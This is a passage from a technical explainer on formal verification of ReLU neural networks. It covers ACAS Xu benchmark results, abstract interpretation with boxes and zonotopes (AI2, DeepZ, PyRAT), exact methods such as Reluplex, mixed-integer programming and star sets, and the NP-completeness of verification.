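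The isomorphic set appears to compare networks with each other. An engineer who retrained a network, for example, could use such a comparison to prove that its outputs stayed close to the old ones. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 questions, proving 46 properties and finding 4 violated. PyRAT and Vibecheck settled only 40 and 38 of the 50, though both had perfect results on the original 186 questions. If each question does involve two networks, an engine has to analyze about twice as many neurons at once. Katz and colleagues met the same difficulty in 2017, when they compared two copies of a network to check its robustness over all inputs and succeeded only with small networks.

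A function is monotonic if raising an input always moves the output in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. For example, one might expect the score for "clear of conflict" to improve steadily as an intruder gets farther away. All 50 monotonicity properties were violated, and four engines found every violation. These results are hard to interpret without knowing the exact properties tested. A network could violate one because of a small fluctuation in its scores that never changes the advice, or because the original table was not monotonic either.

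### Why success here may not carry over to larger networks

Each ReLU neuron has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Engines do well on ACAS Xu because they can rule out most of the combinations without examining each one. For example, when Reluplex split problems into cases, the depth it needed averaged no more than 69 levels for any property.

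Having only five inputs also makes the network easier to verify, because an engine can split the input range into boxes so small that many neurons are either always active or always inactive within a box.

One benchmark in the 2026 competition tests how much engines' performance depends on the number of unstable neurons, meaning neurons whose input can be either positive or negative over the range studied. It includes networks from ACAS Xu and three other benchmarks, rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 questions, some of which used the original networks, while PyRAT settled only 94. The number of neurons is therefore an incomplete measure of difficulty, even when the function stays the same.

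Familiarity may also have helped, because the ten properties have been public since 2017 and developers have had years to tune their engines to them. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning in future competitions. On 200 robustness questions about larger networks that classify small colour photographs, α,β-CROWN settled 80% and PyRAT 59.5%, with a time limit of 100 seconds. The benchmark leaves out questions that a simple method could prove, so the larger networks look somewhat harder to verify than they would on a random selection of images.

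## How does AI2 analyse a network?

AI2 is a verifier that Gehr and colleagues published in 2018. It encloses all the allowed inputs in a geometric shape, works out what each layer does to that shape, and checks whether the final shape meets the output condition. AI2 needs only one pass through the network, so it could handle much larger networks than Reluplex, the engine that Katz and colleagues had used on ACAS Xu a year earlier. However, it is incomplete, meaning it sometimes cannot decide whether a property holds. Newer engines have replaced AI2, but several still use the same kinds of shapes.

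### Shapes instead of single inputs

AI2 stands for "Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence". Abstract interpretation is a theory for approximating what a program can do without running it on every input. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in the late 1970s, and engineers use it to check conventional software in critical systems. For example, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes Astrée, a tool that checks C programs of up to a few million lines for errors such as overflows and invalid memory accesses.

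When a computer runs a network normally, it starts with one input and calculates one output. Abstract interpretation starts with a shape that contains every allowed input. Each operation in the network has a matching operation on shapes, called an abstract transformer. The new shape must contain every result that the original operation could give for any point in the old shape. Gehr and colleagues write this rule as:

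T(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(T#(a))

Here a describes a shape, γ(a) is the set of points inside it, T applies the original operation to every point, and T# is the abstract transformer. If every transformer obeys the rule, the final shape over-approximates the network's outputs, so the property holds if the whole shape meets the output condition.

The simplest shape is a box, which stores a lowest and a highest value for each number. Take the small network from the first section, which has two inputs between -1 and 1 and computes y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2). With boxes, the analysis goes like this:

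- x1 + x2 lies between -2 and 2, and so does x1 - x2.
- After the ReLUs, both values lie between 0 and 2.
- Their sum, y, lies between 0 and 4.

The true range of y is 0 to 2. The boxes prove that y is at most 5, but they cannot prove that it is at most 2.5, even though this is true. Their range is too wide because y could reach 4 only if x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 were both 2, which would require x2 to be both 1 and -1. A box has a separate range for each value, so it cannot rule out impossible combinations like this one.

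### Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra

*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives an even simpler example. If x lies between -1 and 1, then x - x is 0, but subtracting the box for x from itself gives a range from -2 to 2.

Zonotopes avoid this problem. A zonotope is a convex shape that is symmetric about its centre, such as a regular hexagon. Its description writes each number as a centre plus weighted noise terms:

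xᵢ = βᵢ + αᵢ₁ε₁ + αᵢ₂ε₂ + … + αᵢₘεₘ

The centre is βᵢ, the weights are the α values, and each noise term ε can take any value from -1 to 1. A zonotope records the links between numbers by letting them share noise terms. In the example above, x = ε₁, so x - x = ε₁ - ε₁ = 0.

Most of the arithmetic in a network consists of weighted sums, which zonotopes handle exactly. Suppose a neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Substituting the formulas for x₁ and x₂ gives a new centre, w₁β₁ + w₂β₂ + b, and a new weight for each noise term, w₁α₁ⱼ + w₂α₂ⱼ. The result has the same form and noise terms, so the step neither adds false points nor loses real ones. To find a number's range, the engine adds up the absolute values of its noise terms' weights. The range runs from the centre minus this total to the centre plus this total.

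Shared noise terms also help with the final check. In an example from Lemesle and colleagues, two outputs are y₀ = 3ε₀ + 2ε₁ - 2 and y₁ = ε₀ + 2ε₁, and the property is that y₀ is never larger than y₁. Taken separately, y₀ ranges from -7 to 3 and y₁ from -3 to 3. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove the property. But y₀ - y₁ is 2ε₀ - 2, which is never above 0, so the property holds. A robustness check needs this kind of comparison between the scores of two labels.

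A polyhedron can be any convex shape with flat sides, described by a list of linear inequalities. It can fit a set of points more tightly than a zonotope can. Gehr and colleagues compare the three shapes on the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The network in their example calculates 2x₁ - x₂, and the property to verify is that the result is at least -2.

| Shape | Whole-number points inside | Lowest value of 2x₁ - x₂ |
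|---|---|---|
| The four points themselves | 4 | -1 |
| Polyhedron | 5 | -1 |
| Zonotope | 7 | -2 |
| Box | 9 | -3 |

The polyhedron and the zonotope both prove the property, and the box does not.

The more precise shapes take more computation. Boxes, the least precise, need only about twice as many calculations as running the network once. The computation for a zonotope grows with the number of noise terms multiplied by the number of values it describes. Polyhedra, the most precise, are so slow that AI2 took several days with them on the smallest networks in its experiments. Zonotopes fall between the two, and *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) still describes them as a good trade-off between efficiency and expressivity.

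### How AI2 handles each layer

AI2 first rewrites the network as a chain of "conditional affine transformations". An affine transformation computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. A conditional one uses simple comparisons between values to choose which of several affine transformations to apply. AI2 then needs only two kinds of abstract transformer, one for affine transformations and one for choosing between them.

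Fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every value from the previous layer, are already weighted sums followed by ReLUs. Convolutional layers, which are common in image networks, slide a small grid of weights across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. AI2 turns a convolutional layer into one large table of weights in which the same few numbers repeat. For example, sliding a 2 by 2 grid across a 4 by 4 image gives nine results, so the table has nine rows and 16 columns.

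For a ReLU, AI2 treats the two cases separately, working through a zonotope one neuron at a time:

1. It cuts the zonotope into a part where the sum is zero or more and a part where the sum is negative. Gehr and colleagues call this a "meet".
2. It leaves the first part unchanged and sets the neuron's value to zero in the second.
3. It encloses both parts in a single new zonotope, which is called a "join".

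When a neuron's sum is always positive or always negative over the shape, one of the parts is empty and the step adds no error. Otherwise, the result can be too large. Zonotopes are symmetric, but half of one usually isn't, so AI2 has to enclose each half in a slightly larger zonotope. The join then fills in the space between the two halves.

Max pooling layers shrink an image by keeping only the largest value in each small rectangle. In a 2 by 2 rectangle, any of the four values could be the largest, so AI2 cuts the shape that contains the layer's possible inputs into four parts, one for each case. It keeps the largest value in each part and then joins the parts.

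AI2 can keep several zonotopes instead of merging them into one, so that it loses less precision in joins. Keeping all of them would soon take too much computation because the number could double at each neuron, so AI2 sets a limit, such as 64. Above that limit, it merges the two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have the closest centres. A higher limit gives more precise results but takes longer.

After the last layer, AI2 checks whether the final shape overlaps the region that the property forbids. If they do not overlap, AI2 has proved the property.

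### What AI2 could prove

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on 20 networks that classify handwritten digits or small colour photographs. The fully connected networks had 60 to 1,800 neurons, and the largest convolutional network had about 53,000. By comparison, an ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons.

Each property required a network's label for a picture to stay the same when the lighting changed. Any pixel with a brightness of at least 1 - δ could become brighter, up to the maximum of 1, while the others stayed the same. For one picture of an 8 and δ = 0.085, 84 of the 784 pixels could change, which gives more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ possible images in 64-bit arithmetic. For each type of image, the researchers used ten pictures and six values of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, which gave 60 properties per network.

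AI2 needed at most 1.5 minutes per property on the convolutional digit network and at most an hour on the convolutional photograph network. It proved every property at the smallest δ and at least one at the largest. On the convolutional digit network, AI2 proved no properties with boxes for δ of 0.025 or more, but it proved 80% with zonotopes at 0.025 and 0.045. On the 1,800-neuron networks, it proved 43 of the 60 digit properties with zonotopes and 11 with boxes. For photographs, it proved 35 with zonotopes and 25 with boxes.

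The comparison with Reluplex used only the fully connected digit networks because Reluplex could not handle convolutional layers. Each engine had an hour per property. On networks with up to 600 neurons, the two engines proved about the same number of properties. On a network with 1,200 neurons, AI2 with up to 64 zonotopes proved 57 of the 60 properties and Reluplex proved 3. On the network with 1,800 neurons, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex proved none.

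Reluplex found counterexamples to some properties of the largest network, which AI2 was not designed to do. Without the time limit, Reluplex often ran for more than 24 hours on properties that AI2 had proved in minutes.

These results show that approximation can make much larger networks manageable, but the lighting property is a fairly weak requirement. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, most pixels are dark and cannot change. The usual local robustness property lets every pixel change, which is normally harder to prove. Ten pictures per type is also a small sample.

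### Using AI2 to compare defences

Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to measure how well different training methods protect a network from adversarial examples. They tested against the quick attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, which moves an image in a direction that is likely to cause an error. For each of 20 images, they searched for the longest step in that direction along which AI2 could prove that the label never changed. The inputs along each step form a line segment, which is a zonotope, so AI2 could represent them exactly.

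The average proven step was 0.026 for a network without any defence, 0.031 after training against the quick attack, and 0.042 after training that also used attacks on other networks. It was 0.209 after training against projected gradient descent, the stronger attack that takes many small steps. The network trained against projected gradient descent also had the longest proven step on each of the 20 images.

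These numbers are proven, so a better attack along the same line cannot show that they are too high, as it could for a score based on attacks. However, a network may have a longer proven step either because it is more robust or because its zonotopes stay tighter, and the experiment cannot fully separate these explanations. The proofs also cover only one direction from each image, so an adversarial example could still exist in another direction.

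### DeepZ and a faster rule for ReLU

AI2's weakest point was its treatment of ReLU. It cuts and joins zonotopes for every neuron, which is slow, and both steps can add many false points. Later in 2018, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues) introduced DeepZ, an engine that replaces both steps with a single formula.

Suppose a neuron's sum x lies between l and u. If l is positive, the output is x, and if u is zero or negative, the output is 0. These cases are exact. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and DeepZ uses:

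ReLU(x) → λx + μ + μ·ε_new

where λ = u / (u - l) and μ = -u·l / (2(u - l))

On a graph, the formula encloses the bent ReLU curve between two parallel lines with slope λ. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, and the lower line touches it at the bend. The new noise term ε_new covers the gap between the lines. Singh and colleagues proved that no other slope gives a parallelogram with a smaller area. The calculation is quick because its running time grows in proportion to the number of noise terms.

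In the small network, both sums lie between -2 and 2, so λ and μ are both 0.5. The inputs are x1 = ε₁ and x2 = ε₂, and the rest follows:

- h1 = 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5 + 0.5ε₃
- h2 = 0.5ε₁ - 0.5ε₂ + 0.5 + 0.5ε₄
- y = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄

The ε₂ terms cancel, and y lies between -1 and 3. The upper limit is better than the 4 that boxes gave, but still not low enough to prove "y is at most 2.5". The lower limit is worse than with boxes. A sum of two ReLUs can never be negative, but the lower of the two parallel lines drops below zero when x is negative.

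DeepZ is not always more precise than AI2. Working through the small network by hand with AI2's cutting and joining shows that y lies between -2 and 2, which is enough to prove that y is at most 2.5. This assumes that the join returns the larger part when one part lies inside the other, as it does in Gehr and colleagues' example. But on a digit network with 610 neurons, Singh and colleagues found DeepZ much faster and much more precise than AI2.

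DeepZ's developers also tested it on far larger networks. On a digit network with 88,500 neurons, DeepZ proved 97% of the robustness properties at ε = 0.1, in an average of 133 seconds each. Every pixel could change by up to 0.1, so these properties were broader than AI2's lighting test. However, the developers had trained this network with DiffAI, which uses abstract interpretation during training and tends to make networks easier to verify. On another DiffAI-trained network, with about 35,000 neurons, DeepZ proved 97% of the properties at ε = 0.1 but 37% at ε = 0.3. On a photograph network, it proved only half of the properties at ε = 0.006.

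### Why undecided does not mean violated

For the small network, DeepZ's upper limit of 3 leaves "y is at most 2.5" undecided, even though the property is true.

*Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) works through a similar case. The example network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and the property is that the first output is always larger than the second. DeepZ calculates that the first output lies between 1.65 and 8.25 and the second between 1.5 and 3.6. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove the property. Subtracting the second zonotope from the first doesn't prove it either, because the difference could still be as low as -0.45.

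The researchers then used optimisation programs to calculate tighter ranges for some of the neurons. With these ranges, the first output is at least 3.25 and the second is at most 3, so the property holds. DeepZ had failed on the same network because the error from one unstable neuron carried over into the next layer, where another unstable neuron added to it. Such errors can build up through the many layers of a deep network.

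### From ERAN to PyRAT

The same group at ETH Zurich combined its methods in a toolkit called ERAN. ETH Zurich says ERAN can do everything AI2 could, so it recommends comparing new engines with ERAN instead. The toolkit contains DeepZ, a related method called DeepPoly that uses linear bounds, and versions of both that use optimisation programs for more precision. If ERAN cannot prove that an image is robust, it searches for an adversarial example. It reports "Verified unsafe" if it finds one and "Failed" if it does not.

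ERAN also has a complete mode, which the developers used to settle the ten ACAS Xu properties. The average time per network ranged from 1.1 seconds for property 4 to 111 seconds for property 8. Property 6, which had taken Reluplex 50 hours, took ERAN 10 seconds.

PyRAT, which CEA has developed since 2019, is a more recent engine that relies on zonotopes. Ladner and colleagues report that it came third in the 2026 competition. PyRAT always calculates boxes alongside its other shapes because this takes little computation and sometimes gives tighter limits. For the small network, boxes show that neither ReLU's output can be negative. Combining this with the DeepZ formula narrows y to between 0 and 3.

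PyRAT can also use constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes with additional linear inequalities. For each unstable ReLU, it adds the conditions that the output is at least 0 and at least as large as the input. These conditions exclude the impossible values below the ReLU curve, but finding the range of a value then requires solving an optimisation problem, which takes longer.

If the shapes are still too large, PyRAT splits the problem into smaller ones and analyses each separately. Its first way of doing this is to split the range of an input. It chooses the input by multiplying the width of each range by an estimate of that input's influence on the property. For the small network, splitting can settle "y is at most 2.5" as follows:

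1. With x1 between -1 and 0, the DeepZ formula shows that y is at most 1.33, so this half is finished.
2. With x1 between 0 and 1, it gives a limit of 2.67, which is not low enough.
3. Splitting this half again, at x2 = 0, gives a limit of exactly 2.5 in both quarters, which completes the proof.

The last step works because in each quarter one of the two sums can no longer be negative, so the formula for that neuron is exact.

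PyRAT can also split on a ReLU, analysing the network once with the neuron's sum positive and once with it negative. In each case the ReLU becomes a linear function. Once PyRAT has split every unstable ReLU, no approximation is left, so with unlimited time it would settle any property of a ReLU network. Before the main analysis, it also looks for counterexamples using random inputs and adversarial attacks.

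Lemesle and colleagues compared these options on the competition's 186 ACAS Xu questions, with the same time limit per question:

| Method | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 4 | 13 | 169 | 27 seconds |
| Constrained zonotopes | 42 | 13 | 131 | 2.3 minutes |
| Zonotopes, splitting inputs | 133 | 45 | 8 | 56 minutes |
| Constrained zonotopes, splitting inputs | 138 | 47 | 1 | 49 minutes |
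| Constrained zonotopes, splitting ReLUs | 83 | 42 | 61 | 3.1 hours |

A single pass with ordinary zonotopes proved only four ACAS Xu properties, so an engine like AI2 would be of little use on them without splitting. The properties cover wide input ranges, which makes many neurons unstable. Splitting inputs was far more effective than splitting ReLUs because the networks have only five inputs.

For a photograph classifier with 3,072 inputs and about 2.5 million weights, however, splitting ReLUs worked better than splitting inputs. Constrained zonotopes had already proved eight of 100 properties. Splitting inputs proved no others, while splitting ReLUs raised the total to 32. Attacks found counterexamples for another 12, which left 56 undecided.

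PyRAT also guards against rounding errors. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so a calculated result may be slightly too high or too low. In its safe mode, PyRAT rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the exact result always lies between them. DeepZ used the same precaution in 2018. PyRAT's safe mode works only on ordinary processors, because the program cannot control the direction of rounding on graphics chips. Users who need the speed of a graphics chip for a large network therefore lose this guarantee.

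Rounding matters less in networks that do most of their arithmetic with whole numbers, which engineers often prefer for small onboard computers. Airbus worked with CEA to verify ACAS Xu networks of this kind, and the resulting design uses the networks only in situations where PyRAT has verified them. But converting a network to whole numbers introduces other errors, and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) builds on AI2's framework to analyse them.

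## How do exact engines reach a definite yes or no?

An exact engine splits a verification problem into cases until it no longer needs to approximate. Given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. This works because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and a computer can check each piece completely. The number of pieces can be enormous, so a good engine avoids examining most of them.

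### One linear problem per pattern

A ReLU neuron is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" when its sum is negative. Once an engine has fixed every neuron as on or off, only weighted sums remain, so the network is linear. Finding the highest output is then a linear program, the problem of maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. Computers solve such problems quickly, even with thousands of variables.

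The small network from the first section computes y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2), with both inputs between -1 and 1. It has two neurons and therefore four patterns:

| x1 + x2 | x1 - x2 | Inputs with this pattern | Formula | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x1 is at least \|x2\| | y = 2·x1 | 0 to 2 |
| On | Off | x2 is at least \|x1\| | y = x1 + x2 | 0 to 2 |
| Off | On | -x2 is at least \|x1\| | y = x1 - x2 | 0 to 2 |
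| Off | Off | -x1 is at least \|x2\| | y = 0 | 0 |

The four cases cover the whole square, so the exact range of y is 0 to 2. This proves "y is at most 2.5", which a single pass with boxes or DeepZ left undecided.

Only unstable neurons need two cases, because the others stay on or stay off over the whole input range. With n unstable neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ linear problems, one for each on/off pattern, but many patterns never occur. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) trained a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 neurons. Of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations, only 91 occurred in the input range. Each neuron in such a network switches on or off along a straight line, and 20 lines can cut a plane into at most 211 pieces. This limit rises steeply with the number of inputs, which is one reason image networks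 are much harder to verify.

### Why no known method is always fast

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if a computer can also quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A method that verified every network quickly would therefore also solve thousands of other problems quickly, and nobody has found a method that does so for any of them.

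The problem of deciding whether any allowed input breaks the rule is in NP, because a computer can check the on-off pattern of a violation by solving one linear program. The pattern takes only one bit per neuron.

Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as evidence in their 2017 proof. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that this leaves a gap because writing down that input might take an enormous number of digits. They filled it with the argument from patterns, which also implies that if any violating input exists, a reasonably short one does too.

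The other half of the proof translates logic puzzles called 3-SAT into networks. To solve one, you choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause has three parts joined by "or", such as "A or B or not C". The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2026 competition contains 100 networks made from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. According to Ladner and colleagues, each network has one hidden neuron per clause, two per variable, and two outputs.

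Here is a puzzle with shorter clauses that has no solution: "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B". Each way of choosing A and B breaks one clause. A network with the benchmark's layout can represent the puzzle using inputs a and b between 0 and 1, where 1 means true:

- y1 = 1 - ReLU(1 - a - b) - ReLU(b - a) - ReLU(a - b) - ReLU(a + b - 1)
- y2 = 1 - ReLU(a - ½) - ReLU(½ - a) - ReLU(b - ½) - ReLU(½ - b)

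Each ReLU in y1 stands for a clause and is zero when that clause holds. For example, if a and b are both 1, the last clause fails and y1 is 0. A solution to the puzzle would give y1 = 1.

But a = b = ½ also gives y1 = 1, even though the puzzle allows only true (1) or false (0). The second output, y2, excludes such inputs because it is 0 when each input is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. An engine that proves there is no such input has proved that the puzzle is unsolvable.

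Katz and colleagues mistakenly used a different formula at this step to exclude in-between values. Sälzer and Lange showed that it accepts every value from 0 to 1, but that the proof works with the corrected formula. They also showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

This result concerns the worst case, such as a network built to encode a logic puzzle. Many networks trained for ordinary tasks are much easier to verify than their number of neurons suggests.

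### Reluplex repairs neurons before splitting

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a starting value, then repeatedly corrects values outside their limits and adjusts others to keep the equations true. Simplex cannot handle a ReLU directly because the function has a bend.

Reluplex uses two variables for each neuron, b for the sum that goes into the ReLU and f for the output. It first looks for values that meet all the linear conditions, ignoring the rule that f = max(0, b). It then repairs neurons whose b and f break that rule.

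Suppose the property is "y is at most 1.5" for the small network. Reluplex looks for an input that makes y at least 1.5, and one possible run goes like this:

1. All variables start at 0. The engine raises y to 1.5, and since y = f1 + f2, it also raises f1 to 1.5.
2. f1 no longer matches b1, which is still 0, so the engine raises b1 to 1.5.
3. Since b1 = x1 + x2, the inputs must add up to 1.5. The engine sets x1 to 1, its upper limit, and x2 to 0.5.
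4. These inputs make b2 = 0.5, so the engine raises f2 from 0 to 0.5. This raises y to 2.

Everything now fits, and the input (1, 0.5) is a counterexample. The engine never had to decide in advance which neurons were on.

Repairs alone cannot always settle whether a property holds. Fixing one neuron may break another, and if the property does hold, no consistent set of values exists. Once Reluplex has tried to repair the same neuron five times, a limit Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, it splits the problem into one case with the neuron on and another with it off. Splitting guarantees that the method eventually finishes, at least with exact arithmetic.

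Reluplex also tightens the limits on variables as it runs. If the new limits show that a neuron's sum must be positive, that neuron needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the states of all the others. When a case leads to a contradiction, the engine identifies the split that caused it. If that was the fifth of eight splits, the engine can undo the last three at once.

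Each ACAS Xu network has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, but with these shortcuts Reluplex needed an average of only about 37,000 splits per network for the hardest property it proved on many of them.

### The 2017 results and Marabou

Reluplex was a large step forward in 2017. According to Katz and colleagues, earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

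Katz and colleagues compared their program with five rivals on eight easier questions. Four of the rivals were SMT solvers, which combine logical reasoning with arithmetic. Two of these answered none of the questions and the other two answered two each. The researchers attributed this to the solvers' lack of direct support for ReLU and their use of exact arithmetic, which is slow. The fifth rival, the commercial optimisation program Gurobi, did better but ran out of time whenever it had to split. The answer to all eight questions was "yes", so the comparison did not test how well the programs could prove that something is impossible.

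Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, uses the same basic approach but also supports other activation functions made of straight-line segments, and it can divide a problem among several processors. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) ran both engines on one ACAS Xu property for all 45 networks. Reluplex took 7.9 hours in total and Marabou took 5.4, with the same verdicts. Marabou took about 31 hours in its mode for dividing up problems.

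Marabou did not enter the 2026 competition, but researchers still build on the original method, Reluplex. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a framework for convolutional networks, which Reluplex could not handle.

### Turning each neuron into a switch

Another exact method writes the network as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The engine gives each unstable neuron a variable a that must be either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and leaves the splitting to a general-purpose optimisation solver such as Gurobi. Tjeng and colleagues used this method to find the exact distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example.

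Suppose a neuron's sum x lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Four inequalities force its output y to equal ReLU(x):

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x - l·(1 - a)

In the small network, both neurons have l = -2 and u = 2, so the last two inequalities become y ≤ 2a and y ≤ x + 2(1 - a). If a = 1, then y ≥ x and y ≤ x, so y = x. If a = 0, then y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ x means that x is not positive.

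A solver does not have to try every combination of switches. It begins by letting each a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The answer may be too high, but it can never be lower than the true maximum. If it is low enough to prove the property, the solver is finished. Otherwise the solver fixes one switch at 0 and then at 1, and calculates a new limit for each case. This procedure is called branch and bound. For "y is at most 2.5", it can go as follows:

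1. With both switches free, y is at most 3, which is too high.
2. With the first neuron off, y is at most 2, so this case is finished.
3. With the first neuron on, the limit is still 3, so the solver also splits on the second neuron.
4. With the second neuron either on or off, y is at most 2, which completes the proof.

Step 2 settled two of the four patterns at once. In a larger network, one good limit can rule out millions of patterns.

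The values of l and u strongly affect the speed, because looser limits usually mean more splitting. If l were -20 and u were 20 for each sum, the four inequalities would still be correct, but the limit in step 1 would be 21 instead of 3. Sälzer and Lange also note that the method needs finite limits for every neuron, which are guaranteed only if the property limits every input.

### Following sets through the network

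Star sets offer a third exact method, which resembles AI2 but does not approximate. A star set is written as a centre c plus basis vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, each multiplied by a coefficient:

x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ, where Pα ≤ q

The expression Pα ≤ q is a list of linear inequalities that the coefficients must satisfy. A zonotope is a star set whose only condition is that each coefficient is in the range from -1 to 1.

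*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) sets out the exact method in full. For a layer's weighted sums, the engine multiplies the star set's centre and basis vectors by the weights, adds the bias to the centre, and leaves the inequalities unchanged. Cutting the set in two only adds one inequality to each half. Each half is still a star set, whereas AI2 had to enclose half a zonotope in a slightly larger zonotope.

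At each neuron, the engine checks whether the sum can take both positive and negative values. If it can't, the engine doesn't need to split the star set. If it can, the engine splits the set where the sum is zero, leaves the positive part unchanged and sets the neuron's value to zero in the other part.

In the small network, the two inputs are α₁ and α₂, and the first layer's sums are α₁ + α₂ and α₁ - α₂. Cutting at the first neuron gives two star sets, and cutting each of those at the second gives four, one for each row of the table above. Together, the four sets contain exactly the outputs the network can produce.

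Every star set keeps the coefficients that describe the original inputs, so an engine can trace bad outputs back to the inputs that cause them. To check the property "y is at most 1.5", it adds the condition y > 1.5 to each of the four final sets. The both-off set is then empty. The both-on set becomes the region where x1 is above 0.75 and at least |x2|, and the other two become small triangles near the corners (1, 1) and (1, -1).

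These three regions contain all the counterexamples and cover about 14% of the input square. Reluplex and mixed-integer solvers normally stop after finding one counterexample, so they don't show whether violations are rare or affect a large part of the input range. The full set is much more useful to an engineer who wants to retrain a network or restrict its use.

The main drawback is that the number of star sets can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Engines therefore also have an approximate mode, which replaces each split with one new coefficient and three inequalities:

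- α_new ≥ 0
- α_new ≥ x
- α_new ≤ u(x - l) / (u - l)

On a graph, these inequalities enclose the ReLU curve in a triangle. A mixed-integer solver gets the same triangle when it lets a switch take any value from 0 to 1. For the small network, the triangle gives y a range of 0 to 3, which is tighter than DeepZ's.

NNV, from Vanderbilt University, has an exact mode and an approximate mode. In the test by Tran and colleagues, who developed NNV, the exact mode settled all 45 networks in 23 minutes, about 20 times faster than Reluplex. The approximate mode took 52 seconds but left 16 networks undecided. Part of NNV's speed advantage over Reluplex may come from its method, which can easily use several processor cores at once.

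### What exact engines do today

Most current engines try faster methods first and use exact analysis only when those fail. In the 2026 competition, NNV first tested sample inputs for a counterexample. If it found none, it tried a rough approximation, then a tighter one, and finally exact star sets where possible. nnenum, an engine from Stony Brook University, also combines star sets with several levels of approximation while remaining complete. n2v is a new version of NNV written in Python, which more machine learning researchers use than MATLAB, NNV's original language.

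Some engines now also combine mixed-integer programming with other methods. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN uses it for smaller networks, after computing tight bounds by another method. Vibecheck uses it alongside star sets and zonotopes. Both engines rely heavily on branch and bound run on graphics chips.

Exact star sets can still be slow, even on small networks. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested the latest version of NNV on 20 questions about ACAS Xu property 3, with a limit of 15 minutes each. The exact mode proved 8, found 3 violations and ran out of time on the other 9. The approximate mode proved 10 and found the same 3 violations, averaging less than a second per question, so it settled two more questions than the exact mode did within the time limit.

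It is unclear why the exact mode did so much worse than in 2020, when it settled this property for all 45 networks. The settings or the number of processor cores may have differed. On 50 questions about networks trained by reinforcement learning, both the exact and approximate modes proved 32 properties, but the exact mode found 15 violations and the approximate mode found 14.

For networks too large for these methods, NNV has a probabilistic mode that draws conclusions from thousands of sample inputs. Tumlin and colleagues used it to check three properties of an object detector, and it reported that all three held, taking about two minutes for each. NNV gives this verdict the same label as a proof, but the guarantee is weaker. With at least 99.9% confidence, the set of outputs that NNV checks covers at least 99.9% of outputs for inputs drawn in the same way as the samples. A rare violation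 could fall outside that set and go unnoticed.

### Activation functions without straight pieces

Exact methods also work for other activation functions made of straight pieces, and Antal and colleagues describe the steps for four of them. Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of setting them to zero, so the engine shrinks the negative half of the star set instead of flattening it. Hard tanh has three pieces, so n neurons can have up to 3ⁿ patterns instead of 2ⁿ. Exact methods can also handle max pooling, because the function is linear for each choice of the largest value.

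Sigmoid and tanh are smooth curves, so no amount of splitting makes a network that uses them exactly linear. In 2020, NNV's exact mode did not cover them, and the engine offered only over-approximations. The same problem affects softmax, which is used in the attention layers of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

An engine can still prove many properties of such networks by enclosing each curve between straight lines and splitting the range into smaller parts. Each split usually makes the enclosure tighter, but some gap remains. If the true highest output exactly equals the limit the property allows, the engine may keep splitting forever without reaching an answer.

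## How do the strongest current engines work?

The strongest current engines quickly compute a limit on a network's output and split the problem into cases only where that limit is too loose. The best-known example is α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. Its basic method dates from 2018, and most later additions either tighten the limits or let a graphics chip process more cases at once.

### Two lines around each ReLU

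The basic method is linear bound propagation, which encloses every neuron between two straight lines and combines these lines into a limit on the network's output. Two groups developed it independently. One published it as CROWN in 2018, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presented the other version, DeepPoly.

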